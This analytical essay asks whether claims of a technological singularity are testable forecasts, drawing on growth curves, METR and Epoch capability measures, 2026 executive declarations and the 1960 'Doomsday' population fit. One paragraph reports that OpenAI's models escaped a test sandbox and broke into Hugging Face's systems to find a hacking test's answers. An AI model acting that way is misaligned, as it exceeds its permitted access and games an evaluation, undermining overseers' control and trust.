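# Whether the technological singularity is a coherent forecast

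## What the singularity is, and what makes a claim a forecast

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which the growth of intelligence or technology becomes so fast that human affairs change beyond recognition. In most versions the cause is a machine more intelligent than any person, and in some it is people whose brains work together with computers. Its critics include Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Gordon Moore, though supporters often cite Moore's law, about the growing number of transistors on a chip, as evidence. In 2026 the heads of several technology companies announced that the singularity had already begun.

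People have used the word "singularity" for quite different claims, some of which can't be true together, so it's hard to say whether they are right without first asking what they mean. Before asking whether a claim about the singularity is true, we also need to ask whether it is a forecast, meaning that some event could settle it.

### Where the idea comes from

The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, often because its value grows without bound, as 1/x does at x = 0. John von Neumann, one of the founders of computer science, is the first person known to have applied it to technological progress. The only evidence is a secondhand sentence in a 1958 tribute to him by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history,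 after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark records an impression of a trend, with no mention of machines or of a mechanism.

In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Critics dispute that this outcome is certain, but Good's definition is still used. Later writers call the underlying process recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, whether humans still do most of the work or none.

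Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction author, popularized the word, first in a 1983 magazine piece and then in a 1993 essay. He too expected machines of greater than human intelligence to build still more intelligent ones, but he was most interested in how this would affect our ability to predict the future. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) quotes his description of the event as "the point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge had run into the problem as a novelist, because an author can't write a convincing character who is much cleverer than the author.

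Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, adopted the term in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He based his argument on long-term trends, which he grouped under a "law of accelerating returns". He placed the singularity at the point when the machine intelligence created in one year is about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. He also expected people to merge with the machines and so escape what he called "the limitations of our biological bodies and brain".

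### Three claims under one name

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted these usages into three schools of thought in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded. He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong claim.

He called the first school Accelerating Change and put Kurzweil in it. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, so people are wrong to expect only about as much change in the future as in the past. Its strong claim is that technological change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

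Vinge's school is called the Event Horizon, after the boundary of a black hole, which no information can cross from the inside. Humans have been the smartest things on the planet for about a hundred thousand years, and the school's core claim is that a world with something smarter in it will differ in kind from ours. The strong form of the claim is that nobody can know what a superhuman intelligence would do without being at least as smart, so the future after one appears is "absolutely unpredictable".

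The Intelligence Explosion is the school of Good and Yudkowsky. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim adds that this loop runs like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering on average more than one further improvement of similar size, until machines far beyond human ability exist. If each improvement triggers only 0.9 others on average, the process dies out after an average of ten improvements in total (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). If each triggers 1.1, the process continues until something outside the loop stops it.

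Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to conflict. People often mix the strong claims, so it helps to compare them in pairs.

A prediction of life in 2099 based on extending Moore's law conflicts with both of the other strong claims if smarter-than-human machines arrive before then. The strong Event Horizon claim rules out predictions past that arrival. The strong Intelligence Explosion claim conflicts with the extended curve itself, because Moore's law describes progress at the speed of human engineers, and once the engineers are machines there is no reason to expect the old doubling time to hold.

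The remaining pair, explosion and horizon, conflicts less strictly. Taken literally, "absolutely unpredictable" rules out predicting that machines will keep improving rapidly, which is what the explosion claim does. The two claims are compatible if the horizon claim is weakened so that details are unpredictable but some overall trends are not. A weak chess player can't predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion in 1997, but can still bet sensibly on who will win. Similarly, a person could hold that machine capability will climb very fast and that nobody can say what the machines will do with it.

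A forecaster can also use the trend lines to date the arrival of machines that match human researchers, and expect an explosion from then on. This combination is probably the most common in practice, and it is consistent as long as the forecaster doesn't extrapolate the old trends past the arrival date.

### Four shapes of growth

Much of the argument depends on what kind of growth "faster and faster" means, and four kinds come up often. Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, so its doubling time is constant. Hyperbolic growth has a doubling time that shrinks fast enough that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Logistic growth looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling, forming an S-shaped curve.

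The table shows four made-up quantities that all start at 1 and reach 2 in year 5. Where t is the year, their formulas are 1 + t/5 (linear), 2^(t/5) (exponential), 10/(10 − t) (hyperbolic) and 10/(1 + 9 × (4/9)^(t/5)) (logistic).

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic (ceiling of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 10 | 3.2 |
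| 10 | 3 | 4 | infinite | 3.6 |
| 20 | 5 | 16 | no value | 7.4 |
| 40 | 9 | 256 | no value | 9.9 |

Somebody who measured these quantities only in years 0 and 5 could not tell them apart. Even in year 10 the exponential and the logistic differ by only a tenth, which a modest measurement error would hide, but by year 40 the exponential is about 26 times the logistic. The hyperbolic quantity takes 5 years to double, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into 10 years. Year 10 is therefore a singularity in von Neumann's mathematical sense. No real quantity becomes infinite, so an equation of this kind fitted to real data must fail before the date of its singularity.

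The exponential column has no such date, which a lot of popular writing gets wrong. The point where an exponential curve seems to take off depends on how many years the chart covers. *Has the singularity begun?*, from the newsletter rationaloptimistsociety, describes exponential technologies as a long, flat line followed by a sharp "whoosh", and tells readers that they are living in the whoosh. On a chart of the exponential column up to year 40, with 256 at the top, the line stays near the bottom for decades and reaches a quarter of the height only in year 30. On a chart of the same column up to year 80, when the value is 65,536, the line reaches a quarter of the height in year 70, and everything on the earlier chart, including the apparent whoosh, lies flat along the bottom.

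Waiting s years turns 2^(t/5) into 2^((t+s)/5), which equals 2^(s/5) × 2^(t/5). This multiplies the old curve by a constant, just as changing units from metres to centimetres would. So every stretch of an exponential looks like every other stretch once the axis is rescaled, and there is no point where the curve "takes off". On a logarithmic axis, where each step up the page is a doubling, the curve is a straight line.

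An exponential trend can still produce an event at a definite date in two ways. It can cross a threshold that matters for some outside reason, such as the level at which a machine does a researcher's job. The date then depends on the threshold, so the forecaster has to specify the threshold. The doubling time can also change, for instance from five years to two and a half. This puts a kink in the straight line on a logarithmic chart, which people can look for in data.

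The word "inflection" is confusing here because business writers use it for a turn upwards. On a logistic curve, the inflection is the point halfway to the ceiling, around year 13.5 in the table, where absolute growth is fastest and after which it slows. Yudkowsky mentions an old list of definitions from the Extropians, a technology-optimist movement, that used "singularity" for this point, which is close to the opposite of what Good had in mind.

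### What a forecast needs

Yudkowsky complained that the Extropian definition had no consequences. A thesis, he wrote, needs an internal structure of argument, with premises and a conclusion, and a definition alone doesn't have one. A forecast needs somewhat more than that, and a dull example shows it better than a grand one. Suppose a demographer looks at a town of 10,000 people that has grown by 2% a year for decades and has land to build on, and says that in ten years it will hold between 11,800 and 12,600 people. That forecast has five parts:

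1. A measured quantity. Here it is residents, and a census counts them.
2. A curve or a mechanism that leads from the present to the predicted state. The demographer has both: growth of 2% a year, and room for new houses.
3. A date or a condition. "In ten years" is a date. "Within five years of the new railway opening" would also do, because anyone can check whether the railway has opened.
4. A range of uncertainty. The curve alone gives about 12,200, and the range tells the reader how far off the demographer expects to be.
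5. An observation that would count against it. A census count of 10,900 would.

A claim is coherent if its parts are consistent with each other and can be tested. A coherent claim can still be false, as the demographer's forecast would be if the town's main employer closed and the population fell to 9,000. "The town will be transformed" is not coherent in this sense, because no census result could show it to be false. A demographer who said that the town will certainly have 12,200 people and that nobody can know its future size would contradict himself. Someone who extends Moore's law past Vinge's horizon makes a similar mistake.

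The software engineer Grady Booch has said that the singularity is too imprecise, and carries too much emotional baggage, for a rational discussion. This is a fair objection to the word, but a weaker one to particular claims, some of which have most of the parts of a forecast. Kurzweil's version has a quantity (computation, per year and per dollar), a curve (exponential) and a date (2045), and it would be less credible if computing stopped getting cheaper. Its weak point is the step from computation to intelligence. Good's argument has a mechanism but no unit to measure it in. Vinge's strong claim implies that no one can forecast what happens after superhuman intelligence arrives, but people can still forecast the arrival, as Vinge did.

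### The declarations of 2026

Unlike all of these, the claims that company heads made in 2026 were about the present. That makes them easier to test in one way, since data should already exist for a change that has started. They still need a measured quantity and a threshold. They also imply a forecast that the change will continue, because nobody would call it the singularity if it soon stopped.

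Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity", and in July Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed. "We are now, like, in the singularity. This is the moment," Altman said in the 25 July episode of Ti Morse's podcast *Relentless*, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*. *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi* (Küstür, 2026) puts the start of the exchange at about 16 minutes and 46 seconds into the recording.

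Altman offered no measure with his claim that "this is the moment". According to Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026), he also believes that the transformation comes gradually, without one dramatic breakthrough, and he has described it as "one crazy exponential". That belief is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim, because no point on an exponential curve stands out from the rest. The most charitable reading is that he thinks AI has crossed some threshold, which he didn't name.

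News coverage tied the remark to OpenAI's disclosure days earlier that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to look for the answers to a hacking test. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reported an expert's objection that the breach doesn't prove the claim. The objection seems right. Most definitions of the singularity concern the rate of improvement, and the break-in is evidence of how skilled the models were in July, but it doesn't show whether that rate had changed.

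For comparison, IBTimes UK reported that traders on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, put the chance that OpenAI would announce artificial general intelligence by the end of the year at 11%. A company announcement is a poor measure of intelligence, but the bet has a date, a probability and an outcome that anyone can check.

The August declaration came from Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe. *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* (Primack and Lawler, 2026) reproduces the company's letter to its investors. In it, Stripe (2026) called the singularity a fuzzy and perhaps overworked term, then said "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning". Kahn describes the brothers as announcing that the world had entered the singularity, which is a much stronger claim than deciding to treat it that way. Patrick Collison had used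 the same start date in the spring. According to Blaze Media's *This company just bet billions on the singularity happening this year* (2026), he opened a conference on 29 April, the 119th day of the year, by calling it "day 119 of the singularity".

The Collisons also gave a reason, which was that Stripe "simply saw a large inflection in long-run trends", such as a huge increase in the rate at which people start new firms. *The silicon god delusion*, in the newsletter ftav, quotes this passage and mocks the letter for stating vague ideas with great certainty, but the passage is the most testable claim in any of these declarations. Kahn obtained some of the figures. The number of companies incorporating through Atlas, a Stripe service, more than doubled. New sign-ups to Stripe rose 50% in a year, the biggest jump the firm has seen. The median new customer of 2026 was earning 50% more than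 the median new customer of 2025 had earned at the same stage.

This claim has measured quantities and a date, and it describes a kink, which is the right sort of thing to look for. But Stripe sells to AI companies (Primack and Lawler report that 88% of the Forbes list of the top 50 are its customers), so a boom in AI start-ups would lift its numbers more than those of the economy at large. A Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of US census data, which Kahn also cites, found one-person firms up 20% since 2025, a real but much smaller change, and the creation of larger firms roughly flat. Less than a year of data also can't distinguish a lasting change in the growth rate from a one-time jump after which the old rate resumes.

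Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made his declaration on 17 October in Bangkok, where he gave the Per Jacobsson Lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. "I believe that this year we've gained convincing evidence that it has now begun," he said, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*. He cited AI's progress on hard problems in mathematics, physics and biology. Accounts of what he meant by "it" vary. Kahn reports that Clark cited Vinge for the idea that AI speeds up science to a pace people will struggle to keep up with, while Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) describes AI development outpacing human control. These are different conditions, because science could advance faster than people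 can follow even if AI development remained under human control.

Clark did cite a number, from a scenario that Anthropic's own economists had modelled. In it, US output grows a little over 9% a year for four years, from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion in 2030. The scenario has a quantity, a date and a condition, which is that the technology keeps improving. But it was an extreme case and Clark attached no probability to it, so an output of $36 trillion in 2030 would not show that he had been wrong. He could fairly reply that the condition had failed, unless someone had specified beforehand how much the technology had to improve.

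Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made the most cautious of the five declarations, that humanity is in the "foothills of the singularity". Kahn traces it to a Stanford University podcast, and the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：人类已经进入了“奇点”时代* (2026), dates it to May. The same article reports his prediction of changes a hundred times greater than those of the Industrial Revolution, but the prediction doesn't specify how to measure them. The "foothills" phrase also sets no timescale, so it would fit a singularity that is a week away or a lifetime away.

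Stripe's claim would be the easiest of the five to turn into a forecast. The Collisons could pick a public series, such as the monthly count of new US firms with employees, and predict that it will grow at least twice as fast through 2029 as it did in the decade before 2026. They could add a range and agree that a return to the old rate by 2028 would mean they had misread 2026. This would be a good forecast about business formation, but they would need a way to measure machine intelligence to make it a forecast about intelligence.

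## Choosing a measure of machine intelligence

Intelligence has no natural unit, unlike new firms, which a census can count. Until somebody fixes a scale, the claim that "machine intelligence is growing exponentially" has no definite meaning. Without one, two people can agree on everything a series of machines can do and still disagree about whether the machines are improving linearly, exponentially or at a slowing rate.

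### Ranking and numbering

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord describes two difficulties. The first is agreeing on which systems are more intelligent than others. AI researchers mostly get around this by testing many skills and combining the scores, but they then have to decide how much each skill counts. Ord also cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who argues instead that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. On that view, if two machines have the same scores, the one that needed less training is more intelligent.

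The other difficulty, which gets much less attention, is that even an agreed ranking of systems doesn't show how far apart they are, just as the finishing order of a race doesn't show the gaps between the runners. Apart from the word "far", Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine needs only a ranking, but any claim about how fast intelligence grows also needs a measure of the gaps.

Ord's example is chess. The model behind chess ratings gives every player a strength, and the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. The familiar Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength, stretched so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Suppose a chess program starts level with a human champion who never improves, and gains 100 Elo points every year. Leaving draws aside, its progress looks like this:

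| Year | Elo lead | Odds of beating the champion | Chance of beating the champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

For the same games, the Elo lead grows linearly, the odds grow exponentially, and the chance of winning follows the upper half of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. Ord notes that some papers contrast chess with other fields by claiming that chess programs improve only linearly, when they could equally have claimed exponential improvement. Which column to use depends on what we want to know. A bookmaker needs the odds, but a champion who wants to know whether he can still win needs the chance of winning, which changed little after year 8.

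Walsh (2016), an AI researcher, pointed out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that exponential growth is linear on a logarithmic scale. He called this a quibble and assumed that machine intelligence has some "appropriate and reasonable scale". That is a large assumption, because taking logarithms preserves every ranking, so the choice between a scale and its logarithm has to rest on something other than evidence about which machine is better.

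An IQ score expresses a person's rank among people of the same age. Test designers convert that rank to a score using a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 130 therefore means that the person did better than about 98% of the comparison group, not that they are 30% more intelligent than average. With about eight billion people alive, the top rank corresponds to an IQ of roughly 195, so the scale couldn't register further improvement in a machine that already outscored everybody. Adjusting scores to keep the average at 100 also hides change over time. As Walsh mentions, the slow rise in test performance over the last century appears only when researchers remove this adjustment.

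"A billion times more intelligent" has no unit. If we read Kurzweil's billion-fold claim as being about computing speed, the unit is calculations per second and the increase is about 30 doublings, but the claim then doesn't specify how much more intelligent the result would be.

### Speed and intelligence

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. He imagines a virtual world of software people. If engineers doubled the speed of the whole world, its inhabitants wouldn't notice unless they could see the outside world, which would seem slower. They would make the same decisions in half the time. If the engineers sped up only the people, they would have longer to think between observations. Their decisions should improve, but perhaps only up to a point, because there may be a limit to what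 anyone can do with a fixed amount of information. Walsh adapts an idea of Vinge's to make the same distinction, arguing that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess.

Extra speed increases intelligence in some cases. Hutter accepts that many AI methods give better answers the longer they run, and a chess program that searches more positions plays better. In tic-tac-toe, a perfect strategy is easy to find, and once a program has it, extra speed doesn't improve its play. How much intelligence extra computation adds depends on the task and the method, so a chart of computing power can't be used as a chart of intelligence.

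Speed may still matter a great deal for human affairs. Ord observes that if AI made AI research ten times faster and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress along the same curve.

### How the two main measures work

Most current arguments about the pace of AI rest on one of two measures. The first is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

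METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and, for most tasks, defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. It then runs the AI model six times on each task. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR next fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. The curve falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the length at which it crosses 50%. METR also publishes a stricter horizon, set at 80%.

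A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. Models usually finish much sooner than people do. A model also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. When METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about two hours and 17 minutes, it looked at tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

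The second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch's statistical model estimates each AI model's ability, each benchmark's difficulty, and how sharply scores on each benchmark rise with ability. Different models take overlapping sets of benchmarks, so Epoch can compare two models that never took the same test. The fit determines only relative positions, so Epoch set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The ECI resembles Elo in that, on any one benchmark, the same gain in points always multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor.

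### One comparison, two impressions

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. METR (2026) gave them time horizons of 3.5 and 214 minutes in a January revision of its estimates. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives them ECI scores of 125.8 and 150.0. A journalist could report a gain of about 6,000% from the time horizons and 19% from the ECI scores.

The 19% is meaningless because it depends on where Epoch set the zero of its scale. If Epoch had added 1,000 to every score, the same gain would be 2%. The gain would still be 24.2 points, so we can compare that figure with the horizon's 5.9 doublings, which gives about four points per doubling.

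The technology writer Ramez Naam reports that Epoch's own rule of thumb is five points per doubling. That rule would predict 4.8 doublings and a horizon of about 100 minutes for GPT-5, instead of 214. But METR's earlier set of tasks had put the two models at 5.4 and 138 minutes, a difference of 4.7 doublings, which nearly matches the rule. The measured improvement between the same two models rose from 26-fold to 61-fold after METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and moved to new testing software. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance.

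Doublings of the horizon may also not be equal steps. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. He found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of about 2 minutes and about 30 minutes, and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. About half of the doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5 fall in the easier range of 2 to 30 minutes.

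### Acceleration since 2024

The table shows the two series side by side. The horizons up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January release, and the two later ones come from Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. The ECI scores come from Epoch. A dash means that these sources give no comparable value.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
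| o1 | December 2024 | – | 142.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 150.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 167 |

In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to about a quarter, or a third of a doubling. The uncertainty in each estimate is larger. The 95% range for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, ran from 170 to 729 minutes.

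METR's January fit gives a doubling time of 196 days when it starts in 2019, 131 days when it starts in 2023, and 89 days when it starts in 2024. The older tasks show a smaller speed-up, to 109 days since 2024.

Fithian's result suggests that part of this speed-up comes from the scale. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of five or six minutes on the new tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour nine months later. Much of that rise was over a range where longer tasks are hardly any harder. Above that range, the horizon went from 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in another nine months, which is 2.4 doublings of about 113 days each. Two uncertain points can't establish a trend, but 113 days is still far shorter than 196, so the acceleration is probably real but smaller than the 89-day figure implies.

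The ECI shows a speed-up at about the same time. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Epoch's September 2026 update gives 14 points a year since September 2024. At five points per doubling, that rate would double the horizon every 130 days. The best score rose by 17 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 a year. On this measure, progress sped up once, in 2024, and has stayed close to a straight line since.

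We can't tell from the time horizon whether 2026 brought another acceleration, because the test has too few long tasks to measure the newest models reliably. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 tasks in the suite took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the range of the data, and small changes in a few results can move that crossing a long way. Naam used the five-point rule to infer a horizon of about 11 hours at 80% reliability for GPT-6 Astra, but that figure is the ECI score converted to different units, so it adds no independent evidence.

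In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's response to the problem, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America (2026) reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

The strongest evidence for a second acceleration comes from unpublished data at one company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines this data, including scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Its main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% range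 of 1.5 to 2.8.

The public ECI shows no jump of that size, partly because it covers different models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up at Mythos and no other change in the rate, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. METR was cautious, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Outsiders have little to check this against because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The 1.9 figure also depends on the scale used, and a scale that gave more weight to gains at the top would produce a bigger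 number from the same test results.

### What survives a change of scale

Ord worked out which statements about growth stay true when we replace a measure with its logarithm. The claim that a quantity grows faster than exponentially can become false. For example, e^(t²) grows faster than any exponential, but its logarithm, t², grows more slowly than any increasing exponential.

Singular growth, which would reach infinity at a finite date, remains singular on a logarithmic scale. The hyperbolic quantity in the earlier table, 10/(10 − t), is 100 at 9.9 years and 1,000 at 9.99 years. Its base-10 logarithm is only 2 and 3 at those times, but it also passes every finite number before year 10, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either one grows without bound, the other does too. Switching between similar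 measures never changes whether there is a singularity or when it occurs.

Forecasters can use data to check whether growth has been faster than exponential so far, but the answer depends on the scale they choose. The question of whether growth is singular has the same answer on all similar scales, but Ord points out that no finite stretch of data can settle it without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. This is one reason he wants AI companies to report how long each round of self-improvement takes.

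If two measures of the same progress aren't similar, one can have a singularity when the other doesn't. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a standard measure in engineering. Suppose a system does one task a minute, gets 90% of them right, and improves by one percentage point a year. At first it fails once every 10 minutes on average. After five years it fails once every 20 minutes, and after nine years once every 100. In year 10 it stops failing, so the mean time between failures is infinite. This curve is hyperbolic and has a mathematical singularity, even though the system only went from 99% to 100% on one kind of task. Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, because it comes from the choice of measure and disappears with a different one.

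Hutter had given a similar example of a chess program whose intelligence, I, rises steadily from 0 to a maximum of 1. If we score the program as 1/(1 − I) instead, the score goes to infinity as the program approaches perfect play. He found the original scale more plausible, since going from 0.500 to 0.501 makes a program only slightly better. But he allowed that a tiny lead might decide the outcome between near-perfect competitors, as a split second can in a race, and that would be a reason to use the second scale.

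Ord considers METR's time horizon somewhat like a mean time between failures. A model with an infinite horizon would complete every task of the kinds METR tests, however long, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from experience. So even a hyperbolic curve that fitted METR's data perfectly would not be evidence that intelligence was heading for a singularity. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than either a hyperbola or a straight line. METR considers a logistic curve a poor choice as long as growth shows no sign of slowing, because early data can't show where growth will level off.

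### What a usable measure would need

To support a forecast of the singularity, a measure needs a unit that means something outside the test. Hours of human work meet this requirement better than index points because an employer knows what an hour of work costs, although Fithian's result shows that equal ratios of hours aren't equal steps in difficulty. The forecaster should also choose the scale before seeing the results and give a reason for it, because a scale chosen afterwards can make the same results look like linear or explosive growth.

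The measure also needs to be able to score models more capable than the best current ones, and its results should stay roughly the same when testers replace some of the tasks. METR's time horizon fell short of both requirements in 2026.

Wide coverage is harder to achieve. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, including self-driving and general computer use, with less reliable data. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, so a single time horizon for AI would be misleading. Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests a machine can mark favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work. In its November update, METR began to address this by asking models to design new AI evaluations, but its researchers found none of them useful. Tasks like this are closer to what Good had in mind, but they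 need human judges, who are slow and may disagree, so a test with wider coverage will tend to be less precise.

A claim that growth is singular also requires infinity on the measure to correspond to something unlimited in the world. A measure built from failure rates can't meet this requirement, because failures can only fall to zero.

A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by predicting when machines will pass a specific threshold, such as METR's staff finding half of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Checking whether machines have passed it doesn't require a scale of intelligence. But dated thresholds can't show that progress is speeding up unless the forecaster also says how far apart they are in intelligence, which does require a scale.

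## Fitting curves to population and economic output

People are much easier to count than intelligence is to measure, and population records go back much further. Several researchers have therefore looked for a singularity in the growth of world population or economic output, since both depend on technology. One forecast put the singularity on 13 November 2026, which has now passed.

### The 1960 forecast

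The forecast came from von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. Their paper, *Doomsday*, begins with the usual account of animal populations, in which fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until crowding slows them down, so their numbers follow a logistic curve. The three argued that humans are different because humans communicate. People who cooperate are like a single player in a game against nature, and a bigger coalition plays better, so a human population should grow faster as it gets larger.

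In exponential growth, a population N grows at the rate dN/dt = aN, where a is constant. Von Foerster and his colleagues replaced this constant with a = a₀N^(1/k), which increases with the population. The solution is N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where K is a constant. This growth is hyperbolic, and N reaches infinity in the year t₀. When k = 1, for example, 1/N falls by the same amount every year, and N becomes infinite when 1/N reaches zero.

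They collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and left out any that seemed to be copied from another source. They then chose the constants that made the squared errors as small as possible, which gave

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is almost 1, so the population in any year is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7%, and the date had a margin of 5.5 years either way, which is too wide to identify a specific day. According to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the chosen day was von Foerster's 115th birthday, which suggests that he meant it as a joke.

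The paper defended the extrapolation by pointing out that it went only 4% beyond the last observation, which is true in years. But world population had doubled about four times between the year 1 and 1958, and the formula required infinitely many more doublings in the next 69 years.

Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted the date using the same formula and the evidence of their own times. Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. This shows that the pattern had lasted a long time, but not that it would continue. The formula fails in the distant past, since it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Von Foerster's group accepted that their assumption about communication loses its meaning that far back, but they had no similar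 way to tell when the formula would stop working in the future.

The forecast specifies a measured quantity, a mechanism, a date and a range, but it is less clear what evidence would count against it. The forecast is that population will approach infinity if it keeps growing as it has for two thousand years. Taken literally, that can't be wrong, because any departure from the curve means that the condition wasn't met. The mechanism is easier to test because, if it is right, growth should speed up as the population gets larger.

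### When the curve and the population parted

The table compares the formula with the actual population. The figures up to 1990 come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and the later ones from the United Nations (2024).

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Actual compared with formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 8% higher |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 13% higher |
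| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 12% higher |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 6% higher |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 70% lower |
| 2024 | 63.0 | 8.2 | 87% lower |

Population exceeded the formula's predictions for three decades, then fell below them in the mid-1990s. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, noted that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says it began falling behind in about 1993.

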